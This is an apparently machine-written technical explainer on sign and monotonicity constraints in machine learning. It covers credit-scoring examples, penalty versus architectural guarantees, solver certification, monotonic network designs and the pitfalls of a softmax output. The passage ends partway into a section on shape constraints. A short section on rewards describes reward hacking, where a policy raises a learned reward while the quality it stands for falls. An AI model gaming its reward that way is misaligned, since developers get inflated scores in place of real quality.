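# Sign and Monotonicity Constraints for Predictable and Auditable AI

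## What sign and monotonicity constraints guarantee

A monotonicity constraint requires that a model's output not go down when a chosen input goes up. A sign constraint is simpler and fixes whether one number inside a model, such as a weight or a term in a reward, may be positive or negative. Lenders use these constraints in credit scoring, security researchers have tried them in malware detection, and some AI researchers now want them in the rewards that train language models and agents.

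Suppose a lender's model scores loan applications, with higher scores for safer ones. An applicant with two missed payments scores 640, but the same applicant scores 655 after reporting a third missed payment and changing nothing else. The lender can't defend that result, and an applicant who noticed the pattern would have a reason to miss a payment.

Ordinary training produces errors like this without anyone intending them. In *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, Wang and Gupta (2020) trained a small neural network on 19,064 law students' records to predict who would pass the bar exam. At an admissions-test score of 15 on the dataset's scale, the network rated a student with a 2.7 grade average as more likely to pass than one with a 3.5. It had probably fitted noise in parts of the range where the data were thin. Test accuracy did not reveal this error, since the network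 scored 94.89% and a simpler model constrained never to penalize a higher grade or test score reached 94.97%.

An auditor could test for such errors, for example by adding a missed payment to a few thousand old applications and checking how the score changes. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) shows how a faulty model can pass this kind of test. Its example uses COMPAS, a dataset about the risk that defendants reoffend, and a network in which 4 of the 13 inputs should push the output upward. Varying each of the four inputs alone for one defendant always moved the output in the right direction. But another record had a higher output, even though it was no higher on any of the four inputs and identical on the other nine. The tests missed this because they all changed a single input from the same starting record, and an input may act differently once another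 has changed. No test set covers all the combinations, which is why an auditor would want a guarantee that holds for every possible applicant.

No US banking rule requires this guarantee. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced a 2011 letter that the credit-scoring literature often cites, calls for checking whether a model is conceptually sound. It isn't binding, doesn't mention monotonicity, and excludes generative and agentic AI. In *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, Tan (2026) calls the requirement a normative commitment and treats a risk score that violates it as inadmissible, however well it predicts. Tan's reason is that a refused borrower should be able to rely on the direction of each input's effect.

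### The definitions

An input is a list of numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ). In the coordinatewise order, x ≤ x′ means that xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ for every i. A function f is monotonic if x ≤ x′ always implies f(x) ≤ f(x′).

Few people want monotonicity in every input. An applicant's occupation code, for example, has no correct direction for the output to move as the code increases. Partial monotonicity requires the inequality only for a chosen set of inputs, comparing two cases that agree on all the others. If the output should fall as an input rises, as a safety score should with missed payments, the same definition applies after reversing that input's sign.

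When each input ranges over its own interval, a smooth function is non-decreasing in the chosen inputs exactly when ∂f/∂xᵢ ≥ 0 for each chosen input i at every point of the domain. If these derivatives are never negative, raising the chosen inputs one at a time to get from x to x′ never lowers the output.

The derivative form is convenient because a training algorithm can compute slopes. But it doesn't work for a yes/no input such as "has this person ever gone bankrupt?", because a slope requires an input that varies continuously. It is also misleading for decision trees, whose output changes in steps, because the slope is zero on both sides of a step down. The order form handles both cases. For a yes/no input, it compares the output at 0 with the output at 1, with everything else equal.

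A sign constraint requires a weight, a derivative or a reward term to be at least zero, or at most zero. In a linear score w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, the partial derivative with respect to xᵢ is wᵢ, so fixing the sign of wᵢ is equivalent to requiring monotonicity in xᵢ. In networks with several layers, however, nonnegative weights are only one of several ways to get monotonicity.

US lending law contains a sign constraint. *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, from the federal consumer finance regulator (the CFPB), allows a statistically sound credit scoring system to use age as a predictor, provided that an elderly applicant's age gets no negative value. In a points system, applicants aged 62 or over must receive at least as many points for age as the most favored younger group. This is weaker than monotonicity in age, because points may fall between ages 30 and 60 if they return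 to at least their earlier maximum at 62.

### Where the guarantee applies and where it doesn't

Two inputs are comparable if one of them is at least as high as the other on every coordinate, and incomparable if each is higher than the other on some coordinate. Monotonicity constrains only comparable pairs. The table illustrates this limit and follows an example from *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?* (Chen and Ye, 2023). The output is the probability of default, which should rise with each of the two counts of late payments. The additive model estimates that probability by adding a separate function of each count.

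| Payments over 60 days late | Payments 30–59 days late | True probability of default | Additive model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The records (0, 1) and (1, 1), written as (long delays, short delays), are comparable because the second has one more long delay and the same number of short ones. Any monotonic model must rate (1, 1) at least as risky as (0, 1), and the additive model does, giving (1, 1) a score of 0.50 and (0, 1) a score of 0.20. Every other comparable pair in the table also satisfies monotonicity.

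The points (1, 1) and (2, 0) are incomparable because the first has more short delays and the second has more long ones, so monotonicity permits either order. Their true probabilities are 0.35 and 0.40, but the additive model predicts 0.50 and 0.40, which reverses the order. A borrower with one late payment of each kind can therefore lower the predicted risk by waiting another month, until the short delay becomes a long one. Chen and Ye point out that this error may never show up in the data. If no training record is at (1, 1), the additive model fits every record exactly, and borrowers who learn the trick will avoid (1, 1) afterwards. Requiring a long delay to count for more than a short one would prevent this particular error.

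Most pairs of cases are also incomparable when there are many inputs. For two random cases with n independent, continuous inputs, the chance that they are comparable is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, which is one half for two inputs and 1 in 512 for ten. Real inputs tend to move together, which raises this chance, but partial monotonicity lowers it because the two cases must also match exactly on every unconstrained input.

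### Hard, soft and certified constraints

The word "constraint" covers promises of very different strength. A hard constraint holds for every setting of the model's parameters, because the architecture can't represent a function that breaks it. Retraining can't undo it. A soft constraint is a penalty during training. Liu and colleagues use a typical one and minimize

L(f) + λ · E[ Σᵢ max(0, −∂f/∂xᵢ)² ],

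where L is the ordinary training loss, the sum runs over the chosen inputs, and the average E runs over points sampled from the domain. The penalty is zero wherever the slopes point the right way and grows with the steepness of any slope that doesn't. The weight λ sets how much accuracy the developer will trade for compliance.

How well a penalty enforces monotonicity depends heavily on the problem. Tan trained networks to score synthetic histories of 24 exposures each, such as monthly credit use, and then compared 128,724 ordered pairs per model. The hard-constrained models had no violations. Networks with a penalty put about 35% of the pairs in the wrong order, hardly better than the 38% to 40% for networks with no constraint. The penalized networks misordered 34% to 44% of the pairs that differed in a single exposure, which made up more than half of the total, and 6% to 29% of the pairs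 that Tan drew at random. Tan reports results for a single penalty weight, and a heavier one would presumably have led to fewer violations with some loss of accuracy.

Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026), in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, got a much better result with a penalty on a problem with one input. It cut the share of checked points with a negative slope from 24% to 0.6%, but only 2 of 100 training runs had no violations. They attribute this to drift. The penalty is zero wherever the constraint already holds, so it doesn't stop the next update from breaking it. Their own soft method, which keeps pulling the slope towards the output of a second, nonnegative network, had no violations in any of the 100 runs, and neither did a hard-constrained architecture. The architecture guarantees the constraint at every input, whereas the soft method was checked only at 10,000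 grid points and could still violate it between them. A grid can cover a single interval densely but not a space of 24 inputs, which probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments.

A monotonicity penalty may not measure violations of monotonicity. *DIM* (Salim, Yu and Zhao, 2025) proposes a penalty that fits a straight line to the model's predictions and penalizes the model wherever its predictions rise more slowly than the line. This also penalizes a curve that rises everywhere but flattens off, although such a curve is monotonic.

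A check after training can certify a constraint. Liu and colleagues train the network with a penalty, then use a solver to find the lowest value that any of the chosen partial derivatives takes in the domain. If that value is at least zero, the constraint is proved. If not, they raise the penalty's weight, λ, and train again. The search is feasible for networks built from ReLU units, which either pass their input on or output zero, because the slope then depends only on which units are active. The computation required grows quickly, and they call an exact solution impractical at around a thousand on/off variables. A solver that stops early still returns a lower bound, which proves the constraint if it is at least zero.

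*Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) checks monotonicity with automated theorem provers, and the violations they find can also be used in training. *A mathematical certification for positivity conditions in Neural Networks* (2024) gives another algorithm for certifying partial monotonicity. Unlike hard constraints, all such certificates cover only one set of weights, so the network needs a new check after any fine-tuning.

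### "With the other inputs fixed"

A hard constraint applies only to comparisons between cases that are identical except in the constrained inputs, so averages over groups can go the other way. Wang and Gupta use the example of a funding model that favors poorer schools within every state. Suppose it funds 60% of poor schools and 50% of rich ones in a high-funding state, and 20% and 10% in a low-funding one. If four fifths of the rich schools are in the high-funding state and four fifths of the poor ones are in the low-funding state, the model funds 42% of rich schools overall and 28% of poor ones, even though it satisfies its constraint in both states. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

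The guarantee also covers only the model's output, not the real-world effects of an action. A borrower who pays off a card may close the account, which can shorten the credit history and change the mix of loans. If the model is unconstrained in those inputs, the score can drop even though the borrower acted sensibly and the model satisfies its constraints. Wang and Gupta contrast their rule, which holds the other inputs fixed, with counterfactual fairness, a causal criterion that changes a protected attribute and lets whatever depends on it change as well.

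The guarantee also depends on which quantities count as inputs. Credit models often use derived features such as the trend in a borrower's balance. If a risk score rises monotonically with that trend, raising the balance in the earliest month flattens the trend and lowers the score, even though the borrower owed more in that month and no less in any other. Tan excludes such features for this reason, while acknowledging that they have predictive value.

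### From credit scores to rewards

Scrutiny of AI training often focuses on the reward. A reward model is a learned function that scores a model's outputs, such as a chatbot's answers, and supplies the training signal. The policy is the rule or network that chooses an agent's actions or a language model's responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, developers fit a reward model to those comparisons, and training then adjusts the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores higher.

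The reward model only approximates what the developers want. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high score usually goes with real quality early in training, but later the policy reaches unfamiliar kinds of output where superficial features dominate the score. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while the quality it stands for stagnates or falls. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses a narrower definition that requires the true objective to fall, and cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which a separate reference model's scores fell after enough optimization. The standard training charts don't show the problem. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) notes that the reward keeps climbing and the policy's measured distance from its starting point stays within its limit.

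A monotonicity constraint applies directly to a reward that combines separate scores, such as those for accuracy, safety and tone, or for the items of a rubric (a weighted list of written criteria). A response that does better on one score and no worse on the others can then never receive a lower reward. In reinforcement learning, "monotonic policy improvement" means that a policy's expected performance doesn't fall from one training step to the next. It doesn't restrict how the policy or the reward responds to any input. Whether training on a stated preference moves a model towards the preferred option is also a separate question.

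Proponents say these constraints make a model's behavior easier to audit and harder to exploit. In Tan's design, every component of the score comes with a one-line proof of its direction, which helps auditors. A monotonic model also rules out an attack described by Liu and colleagues, in which someone gets a higher price estimate by lowering an input that should raise it, such as product quality.

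A model can be easy to audit without being hard to game, and vice versa. The additive credit model in the table is about as easy to audit as a model can be, since two short lists of numbers describe it completely, but a borrower can still game it by paying later. If a large network has passed a solver's monotonicity check, nobody can gain by lowering one constrained input while leaving the others unchanged, but an auditor can't learn from the solver's certificate why the network gave a particular applicant a particular score.

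## Nonnegative weights and monotonic networks

The simplest way to guarantee monotonicity in a neural network is to allow no negative weights. Each layer of a network computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds a constant called a bias to each sum, and applies an activation function. The most common activation function, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Another, the sigmoid, is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Neither function falls as its input rises, so if the weights are also nonnegative, no step in the network can turn an increase into a decrease. Tan traces the method to work by Archer and Wang in 1993 on sorting cases into two classes.

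### The proof

Starting from the input h₀ = x, each layer computes hₗ₊₁ = σ(Wₗhₗ + bₗ), where Wₗ is a matrix of nonnegative weights, bₗ is a list of biases and σ is a non-decreasing activation function. Induction over layers proves that if x ≤ x′, the network's outputs satisfy f(x) ≤ f(x′). *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (Bahmani, 2026) relies on this property in a model of how soft tissue responds to strain.

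1. At the input, h₀ = x ≤ x′ = h₀′.
2. Suppose that hₗ ≤ hₗ′ at some layer. Each entry of Wₗ(hₗ′ − hₗ) is a sum of products of nonnegative numbers, so it is at least zero. Therefore Wₗhₗ + bₗ ≤ Wₗhₗ′ + bₗ. Applying σ to both sides preserves the order, which gives hₗ₊₁ ≤ hₗ₊₁′.
3. Repeating step 2 up to the last layer gives f(x) ≤ f(x′).

The biases are the same on both sides, so they can have any sign. The argument doesn't rely on slopes, so it covers yes/no inputs and activation functions that jump. It also holds when extra connections feed the original input into later layers, as in the material model of *A Complement to Neural Networks for Anisotropic Inelasticity at Finite Strains* (2025), as long as the weights on those connections are also nonnegative.

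A network can be monotonic even if some of its weights are negative. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) has a negative weight on its second term, but it rises from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. This is common in larger networks too. Liu and colleagues took a network that their solver had certified as monotonic and multiplied the weights along every path from a constrained input to the output. Of the 100,000 products, 42,972 were negative. A ban on negative weights therefore excludes many monotonic networks, and the restriction is severe for networks with ReLU units.

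### Keeping the signs during training

Ordinary training moves each weight in whichever direction reduces the error, so it can make weights negative. The simplest way to keep them nonnegative is clipping, which sets any negative weight to zero after every update. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) did this for malware detectors with a built-in option of the Keras software library.

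Alternatively, the developer can train an unrestricted number v and compute the weight from it, as v², |v|, eᵛ or softplus(v) = log(1 + eᵛ). The weight then can't go negative, whatever happens to v. The choice of formula still matters, because the gradient for v is the gradient for the weight multiplied by the formula's own slope:

- Squaring has slope 2v, so a weight that lands exactly on zero stops moving.
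- The exponential's slope equals the weight itself. Small weights change slowly and none ever reaches zero, so the network can't completely ignore an input.
- Softplus behaves like the exponential for small weights, but its slope levels off at 1 for large ones.
- The absolute value has a kink at zero. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) recommends squaring over it for this reason, since a smooth formula converges better.

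Nonnegative weights make a network harder to initialize. Developers usually draw the initial weights at random around zero, so that positive and negative terms roughly cancel. Nonnegative weights can't cancel, so the weighted sums grow with the number of inputs. A sigmoid unit that receives a large sum is on the flat part of its curve, where the gradient is close to zero. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, warn that this kind of poor initialization can slow training considerably.

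### Decreasing and unrestricted inputs

*Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Runje and Shankaranarayana, 2022) uses a list t to set each input's direction. An entry is 1 if the output must increase with that input, −1 if it must decrease, and 0 if the input is unconstrained. In the first layer, a weight w on an input becomes |w| if the input's entry is 1, becomes −|w| if it is −1, and stays w if it is 0. In every later layer, each weight w becomes |w|.

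The induction still works for decreasing inputs once their signs are reversed. A free input has the same value in both cases being compared, so it adds a constant to each first-layer sum, like a bias.

For the same reason, free inputs can pass through an entire unconstrained network before being combined with the constrained ones. Liu and colleagues use this design for chest X-rays. An ordinary image network processes the picture, and the predicted chance of disease must not fall as the patient's age or number of follow-up examinations increases. But an X-ray also contains clues about age, and the network's response to those clues is unconstrained.

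### With ReLU units, the network is always convex

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. For a function of one input, this means that the slope never decreases. A weighted sum of convex functions is convex when the weights are nonnegative, and adding a bias keeps it convex. Applying a convex, non-decreasing function such as ReLU to a convex function also gives a convex function. By the same induction as before, every unit in a ReLU network with nonnegative weights computes a convex function of the input.

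Such a network can't represent diminishing returns because it can only compute convex functions. In the credit example from Chen and Ye, a second short payment delay adds less risk than the first. A sigmoid at the output would bend the curve, but its input would still have to be convex.

The function min(x, 1) on the interval from 0 to 2 shows how large the error can get. It rises with slope 1 until x = 1 and is flat afterwards. Suppose a convex function g stays within ε of it everywhere. Then g(0) ≤ ε and g(2) ≤ 1 + ε, and convexity puts g(1) at or below their average:

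g(1) ≤ (g(0) + g(2)) / 2 ≤ 0.5 + ε.

But g(1) must also be at least 1 − ε. Together, the two bounds give 1 − ε ≤ 0.5 + ε, so ε ≥ 0.25. The straight line 0.25 + 0.5x attains this bound, with errors of exactly 0.25 at 0, 1 and 2. So no network of this type can do better than a straight line, however many units it has. With one negative weight, two ReLU units reproduce the function exactly as ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

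Runje and Shankaranarayana encountered the same limit when they fitted x³ between −1 and 1. The curve is concave (its slope decreases) on the left half, and raising the number of constrained ReLU units from 2 to 32 did not significantly improve the fit there.

Some applications require convexity. *Polyconvex anisotropic hyperelasticity via group symmetrization* (2026) uses it in models of elastic materials and distinguishes two designs. If all weights are nonnegative, the network is convex and monotonic. If only the first layer's weights can take either sign, the output can both fall and rise as an input increases, as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) does, but the network is still limited to convex functions.

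Replacing ReLU with the sigmoid removes the restriction to convex functions. Runje and Shankaranarayana reproduce Daniels and Velikova's theorem that a sigmoid network with positive weights can approximate any continuous monotonic function of k inputs on a closed, bounded region, using at most k hidden layers. With one input, each steep sigmoid is almost a step, and enough small upward steps can approximate any rising curve. But sigmoids bring back the flat gradients, and because each one levels off, the network's output is bounded. Sartor and colleagues point out that such a network can't continue a rising trend beyond its training data. Most later designs try to keep unbounded units like ReLU and avoid convexity another way.

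### Maxima and minima

The min-max network, which Sill introduced in *Monotonic Networks* in 1998, has no ordinary activation function. It computes several linear functions of the input, sorts them into groups, takes the largest value within each group, and outputs the smallest of those maxima:

f(x) = minₖ maxⱼ (wₖⱼ · x − tₖⱼ).

Each weight w is an exponential, or minus an exponential for a decreasing input. Maxima and minima of non-decreasing functions are non-decreasing, so the network is monotonic for any parameters. The maxima produce the convex parts of the surface, and the minimum produces the concave parts. Two groups with one linear function each are enough for min(x, 1), one for x and one for the constant 1. The constant is only approximate, because an exponential is never zero and the slope must therefore be slightly above zero.

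Sill proved that these networks can approximate any continuous monotonic function with bounded slopes. The construction lays a grid over the input space and gives each grid point s its own group. The group's output equals the target's value at s for every input that is no higher than s on any coordinate. Once any coordinate exceeds that of s, the output climbs steeply enough to pass the target's maximum within one grid step. Any input x lies in a grid cell with lowest corner s and highest corner s′. The group for s′ outputs the target's value at s′, and no group outputs less than the target's value at s, so the network's output, the minimum over the groups, lies between these two values. The target's value at x also lies between them, and they get closer as the grid gets finer.

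The proof needs one group per grid point. With ten inputs and ten grid points along each, that would be ten billion groups, so the proof shows what is possible but gives little information about what a network of practical size can learn.

Sill tested monotonic networks by predicting the credit ratings of 196 corporate bonds from ten financial ratios, and they had lower test errors than unconstrained networks. The Wall Street firm that donated the data hadn't disclosed what the ratios were, so Sill first fitted a linear model and took the direction of each constraint from the sign of the corresponding coefficient. The architecture then guaranteed ten directions that nobody had checked against the meaning of the inputs, and it would have enforced a wrong direction just as strictly as a right one.

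Min-max networks also train badly. For any given example, only the one linear function that determines the output receives a gradient. *Smooth Min-Max Monotonic Networks* (2024) argues that training tends to get stuck because the derivatives for the other functions are zero, and it replaces the maximum and minimum with smooth, strictly increasing versions. One such function is log-sum-exp, (1/β) log Σ exp(βaⱼ), which approaches the maximum as β grows but gives every term some gradient.

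*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) extends this design with the Max-Monotone Network, which passes each group's maximum through its own small monotonic network before taking the minimum. It also adds a branch that starts from the largest input. Monotonicity is proved in the same way, one operation at a time.

### Integrating a positive function

A function rises if its slope is positive, and nothing else about the slope matters. Wehenkel and Louppe (2019), in *Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, therefore train an ordinary network f to produce the slope and obtain the output by integration:

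F(x) = ∫₀ˣ f(t) dt + β.

The network f can have any architecture and weights, but its last step maps a number z to z + 1 if z is positive and to eᶻ otherwise, so its output is always above zero. To fit min(x, 1), f needs to be close to 1 up to x = 1 and close to 0 afterwards, and an unconstrained network can make that drop as sharp as the developer likes. Any monotonic function with a continuous derivative is the integral of its derivative, so the design can approximate all such functions.

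A second network processes the other inputs and passes its output to f along with t. These inputs can affect the slope in any way that keeps it positive. This guarantees monotonicity in only one input. Adding up a separate integral for each constrained input would guarantee it for all of them, but the model would then be additive, like the one in the credit example, with no interaction between two kinds of late payment.

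A computer can't evaluate the integral exactly, so Wehenkel and Louppe use a quadrature rule, which evaluates f at selected points and takes a weighted sum. Although the exact integral never falls as x rises, this sum could fall slightly if f changes sharply between the selected points. The more steeply f can change, the more points are needed for a good approximation, so an auditor who relies on this design should ask how many the software uses.

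Wehenkel and Louppe mainly wanted invertible functions for models of probability distributions, and a strictly increasing function has an inverse.

### Units that bend both ways

Each convex activation function σ has a concave counterpart, σ′(x) = −σ(−x), whose graph is that of σ rotated 180 degrees around the origin. For ReLU, the counterpart is min(x, 0). Both functions are non-decreasing, so a network can use both and remain monotonic. One concave unit then fits the earlier example exactly, since 1 + min(x − 1, 0) = min(x, 1).

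Runje and Shankaranarayana divide the units in every layer among three activation functions: the original, its reflection through the origin, and a bounded function built from pieces of both. With ReLU as the original, the bounded function clips its input to the range from −1 to 1. Their proof that the design can approximate any continuous monotonic function uses only the bounded units, which approach step functions as their input weights grow, and then applies the sigmoid theorem. In practice, networks made mostly of unbounded units were easier to train and more accurate. The developer has to choose the proportions of the three functions in advance.

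Sartor and colleagues later showed that the bounded units are unnecessary. ReLU levels off on the left and its twin levels off on the right. Applying one after the other, as in ReLU(min(αx − 0.5, 0) + 1), gives a ramp from 0 to 1 that becomes a step as α grows. They proved that a network with three hidden layers and a linear output can match any non-decreasing function at any finite set of points, provided that its weights are nonnegative and successive layers level off on alternate sides. The proof arranges the points x₁, …, xₙ in order of the target's value and builds the network layer by layer:

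1. For every pair of points with different target values, a unit in the first layer separates the higher-valued point from the lower-valued one with a flat boundary. Nonnegative weights are enough, because the target is monotonic and so the higher-valued point must exceed the other on at least one coordinate.
2. The second layer combines these boundaries into regions. The region for xᵢ contains xᵢ and none of the points that come later in the order.
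3. The third layer combines regions again, so that its i-th unit is active exactly at those points whose target value is at least that of xᵢ.
4. The output adds up the increases from each target value to the next. These are never negative, so the output weights are allowed, and at each point the active increases sum to the right value.

Four layers suffice for any number of inputs, whereas the earlier theorem allowed the depth to grow with that number.

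A ReLU network whose weights are all negative or zero can approximate more functions than one whose weights are all positive or zero. With an even number of layers, the sign reversals cancel, so the output still never decreases as an input increases. Two layers of nonpositive weights with ReLU between them are equivalent to two layers of nonnegative weights with the concave function −ReLU(−x) between them. For example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) = min(x, 1). Four nonpositive layers are therefore equivalent to four nonnegative layers that alternate between convex and concave activations, and they can approximate any continuous monotonic function.

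Sartor and colleagues didn't stop there, since nonpositive weights are just as awkward to initialize. In their final design, the weights have no constraint at all. Each layer splits its weight matrix into a positive part W⁺ and a negative part W⁻ and computes

W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b.

As x rises, σ(x) doesn't fall and σ(−x) doesn't rise. Multiplying σ(−x) by a negative weight reverses its direction, so both terms are non-decreasing. A weight's sign now determines which way the unit bends, not the direction of its output. This makes training simpler, since standard initialization works. But finding that half of such a network's weights are negative doesn't show that it violates the constraint, because the guarantee comes from the layer's formula.

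### Bounded slopes plus a straight line

If a function's slope is never below −λ, adding λx makes it non-decreasing. Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, build on this fact. They train a network g whose slope in every input lies between −λ and λ, and output

f(x) = g(x) + λ Σ xᵢ,

where the sum runs over the constrained inputs. The slope of f in each of those inputs is then between 0 and 2λ.

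Limiting the size of the weights bounds the network's slopes. If the activation function's own slope never exceeds 1, no slope of the network can exceed the product of its layers' matrix norms, where each norm is the largest sum of absolute weights in any column. Rescaling oversized columns keeps that product below λ. The limit has to apply to each slope separately. If it applied to the length of the whole gradient, a network with two constrained inputs could never be flat in both at once, because that would require slopes of −λ in both directions, giving a gradient of length λ√2.

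ReLU is a poor choice for g. The function min(x, 1) has slope 1 up to x = 1 and slope 0 afterwards, so with λ = 0.5, g must have slopes 0.5 and −0.5, the steepest slopes allowed. A ReLU unit has zero slope when it is inactive, and under these weight limits a ReLU network can't even fit |x|. Nolte and colleagues use GroupSort, an activation that sorts small groups of numbers and never shrinks a gradient. Sorting one pair is enough in this example, because g(x) = min(x/2, 1 − x/2).

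The design can approximate only functions with slopes up to 2λ. It cannot fit the square root of x exactly, because that function is infinitely steep at zero, but a larger λ allows a closer approximation. The slope limit is also useful because it bounds how much a small input error can change the output.

The design came from LHCb, an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where protons collide 40 million times a second and software must decide immediately which collisions to keep. Particles with heavy quarks tend to travel a measurable distance before they decay, and their decay products have large sideways momentum. An increase in either quantity should make a collision more interesting. However, the simulated training data also contain extreme values caused by detector faults and labeled "background". An unconstrained network could learn from these to discard extreme events, including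 those that might reveal new physics. The monotonicity constraint prevents this. LHCb was using the network to select data in 2022.

### Certifying an unconstrained network

The solver-based check of Liu and colleagues relies on a formula for the slope. For a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ), the slope in input ℓ is

Σ zᵢ aᵢ wᵢℓ,

where zᵢ is 1 if unit i is active and 0 if not. The solver looks for the combination of zeros and ones with the lowest slope. It also has to respect linear inequalities that tie each zᵢ to the input, so that it considers only combinations that some real input produces.

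The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) shows why those inequalities matter. Its slope is z₁ − z₂. The slope would be −1 if only the second unit were active, but that would require x to be both below 0 and at least 1. The combinations that can occur between 0 and 2 give slopes of 1 and 0. Since the lowest slope is 0, the network is certified as monotonic, even though it would fail a check of the weights' signs.

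With 100 hidden units, the check took under four seconds on a machine with 48 cores. For deeper networks, Liu and colleagues divide the layers into consecutive pairs and certify each pair separately. If every pair is monotonic, so is the whole network. A monotonic network can still fail this test, because two decreasing pairs make an increasing network, so they also penalize violations within each pair during training. They chose pairs because checking single layers would only check the signs of the weights again.

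With the plain penalty, the lowest slope always ended up slightly below zero, so they had to add a small constant to get it there. The penalty's weight started at 1 and rose tenfold after each failed check.

### Monotonic curves on every connection

In a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, each connection between two units has a learned curve instead of a single weight, and each unit sums the outputs of its incoming curves. A developer can plot every curve to see how one unit responds to another. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) requires every curve to rise.

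The curves are B-splines, which are weighted sums of fixed, overlapping bumps. If the weights increase from left to right, so does the curve. To force that order, training sets the first weight freely and obtains each later one by adding an exponential to the one before:

γ₁ = ω₁, γₖ = γₖ₋₁ + exp(ωₖ).

Another exponential keeps the multiplier on each curve positive. Ordinary Kolmogorov-Arnold networks also add a fixed activation called SiLU to every connection. SiLU decreases before it rises, so Krasnov and colleagues replace it with ReLU. The resulting network is monotonic for all parameter values. An earlier version, MonoKAN, met the constraint only for some values, so it had to move the parameters back into the permitted set during training. An implementation has to keep the values between layers inside the interval that the bumps cover, because the ordering rule applies only there.

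Their main theorem concerns networks that turn an input into N features, so that similar cases end up close together. If k of these features both rise and fall, each of the k can be written as a rising part plus a falling part. Flipping the sign of the falling part gives two rising features in place of the original, so N + k monotonic features, at most 2N, can sort a dataset into the same groups. The theorem holds for any architecture, but it covers grouping a finite set of cases, not approximating a given monotonic function. For approximation, stacked layers of rising curves can imitate a sigmoid network with nonnegative weights, so the sigmoid theorem should carry over given enough layers and bumps.

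Lattice models, which interpolate between learned values on a grid, form another family with a hard guarantee.

### A softmax output cancels the constraint

All the proofs above concern a single output number. Classifiers with several classes usually compute one score per class, vₖ, and convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, exp(vₖ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ). Language models use these probabilities to choose each next word fragment. Chorowski and Zurada (2015), in *Learning Understandable Neural Networks With Nonnegative Weight Constraints*, used nonnegative weights to make networks easier to interpret. Fleshman and colleagues report that Chorowski and Zurada also proved that such networks are equivalent to unconstrained ones under a softmax.

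Even when all weights are nonnegative, a class probability can fall as an input rises, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. For example, if two classes have scores v₁ = −x and v₂ = 0, the network has a negative weight and the first class becomes less likely as x rises. Adding x to both scores gives v₁ = 0 and v₂ = x, which removes the negative weight but leaves the probabilities unchanged. The probability of the first class still drops from 0.50 to 0.27 when x goes from 0 to 1.

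The trick extends to deep networks through a decomposition described in *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026). Suppose the values at some layer have the form a − c, where a and c are both non-decreasing in the input. At the input itself, a = x and c = 0. Split the next weight matrix as W = W⁺ − W⁻, this time with both parts nonnegative. Then W(a − c) + b = p − q, with

p = W⁺a + W⁻c + b and q = W⁻a + W⁺c.

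Since ReLU(p − q) = max(p, q) − q, each value in the next layer is again a difference of two non-decreasing functions built from nonnegative weights and maxima. Every output score therefore has the form vₖ = aₖ − cₖ. Adding the sum of all the cⱼ to every score cancels the negative terms without changing the softmax probabilities. So for any ReLU classifier with a softmax, there is a classifier with no negative weights that gives the same probabilities for every input.

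Nonnegative weights make each class's score rise with the inputs, but they don't ensure that the class's probability rises too. Runje and Shankaranarayana list softmax as a possible final step for their network, but a classifier built that way would guarantee monotonicity only for the scores, not for the probabilities that people use.

With two classes, a network can stay monotonic by passing a single score through a sigmoid, which preserves order. For more classes, Fleshman and colleagues give each class its own sigmoid, whose output is monotonic. But they then divide each output by the total so that the probabilities sum to one, and a class's probability can fall when the other outputs rise faster. A developer can also constrain the probability itself. Liu and colleagues did this for a network that tells two handwritten digits apart, requiring the probability of one digit to rise with one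 internal unit and fall with another.

### What each method guarantees

The table assumes a single output and a closed, bounded range of inputs. "Every function" means that a large enough network can approximate any continuous monotonic function as closely as desired.

| Method | Monotonic for all parameters? | Can approximate every function? |
|---|---|---|
| Nonnegative weights, ReLU | Yes | No, only convex ones |
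| Nonnegative weights, sigmoid | Yes | Yes |
| Sill's min-max network | Yes | Yes |
| Integral of a positive network | Yes, in one input and up to numerical error | Yes, for one constrained input |
| Convex, concave and bounded units | Yes | Yes |
| Layers that level off on alternate sides | Yes | Yes, with four layers |
| Bounded slopes plus a linear term | Yes | Only slopes up to 2λ, but λ can be raised |
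| ReLU network with a solver's certificate | No, only for the certified weights | Yes, since ReLU units can compute maxima and minima |
| Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold network | Yes | Probably, by imitating sigmoid units |

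## Constraints on shape beyond direction

A monotonic score can still produce bad rankings. Suppose an app ranks coffee shops, and its score never falls when a shop's average rating or number of reviews goes up. The score may rise without limit as the number of reviews grows, so that a mediocre shop with 50,000 reviews outranks every good shop in town. It may also give the rating so little weight that a one-star shop 100 meters away outranks a five-star shop 200 meters away. Both rankings satisfy the monotonicity constraint. To exclude them, a developer has to limit how fast the score rises or how much one input counts compared with another.

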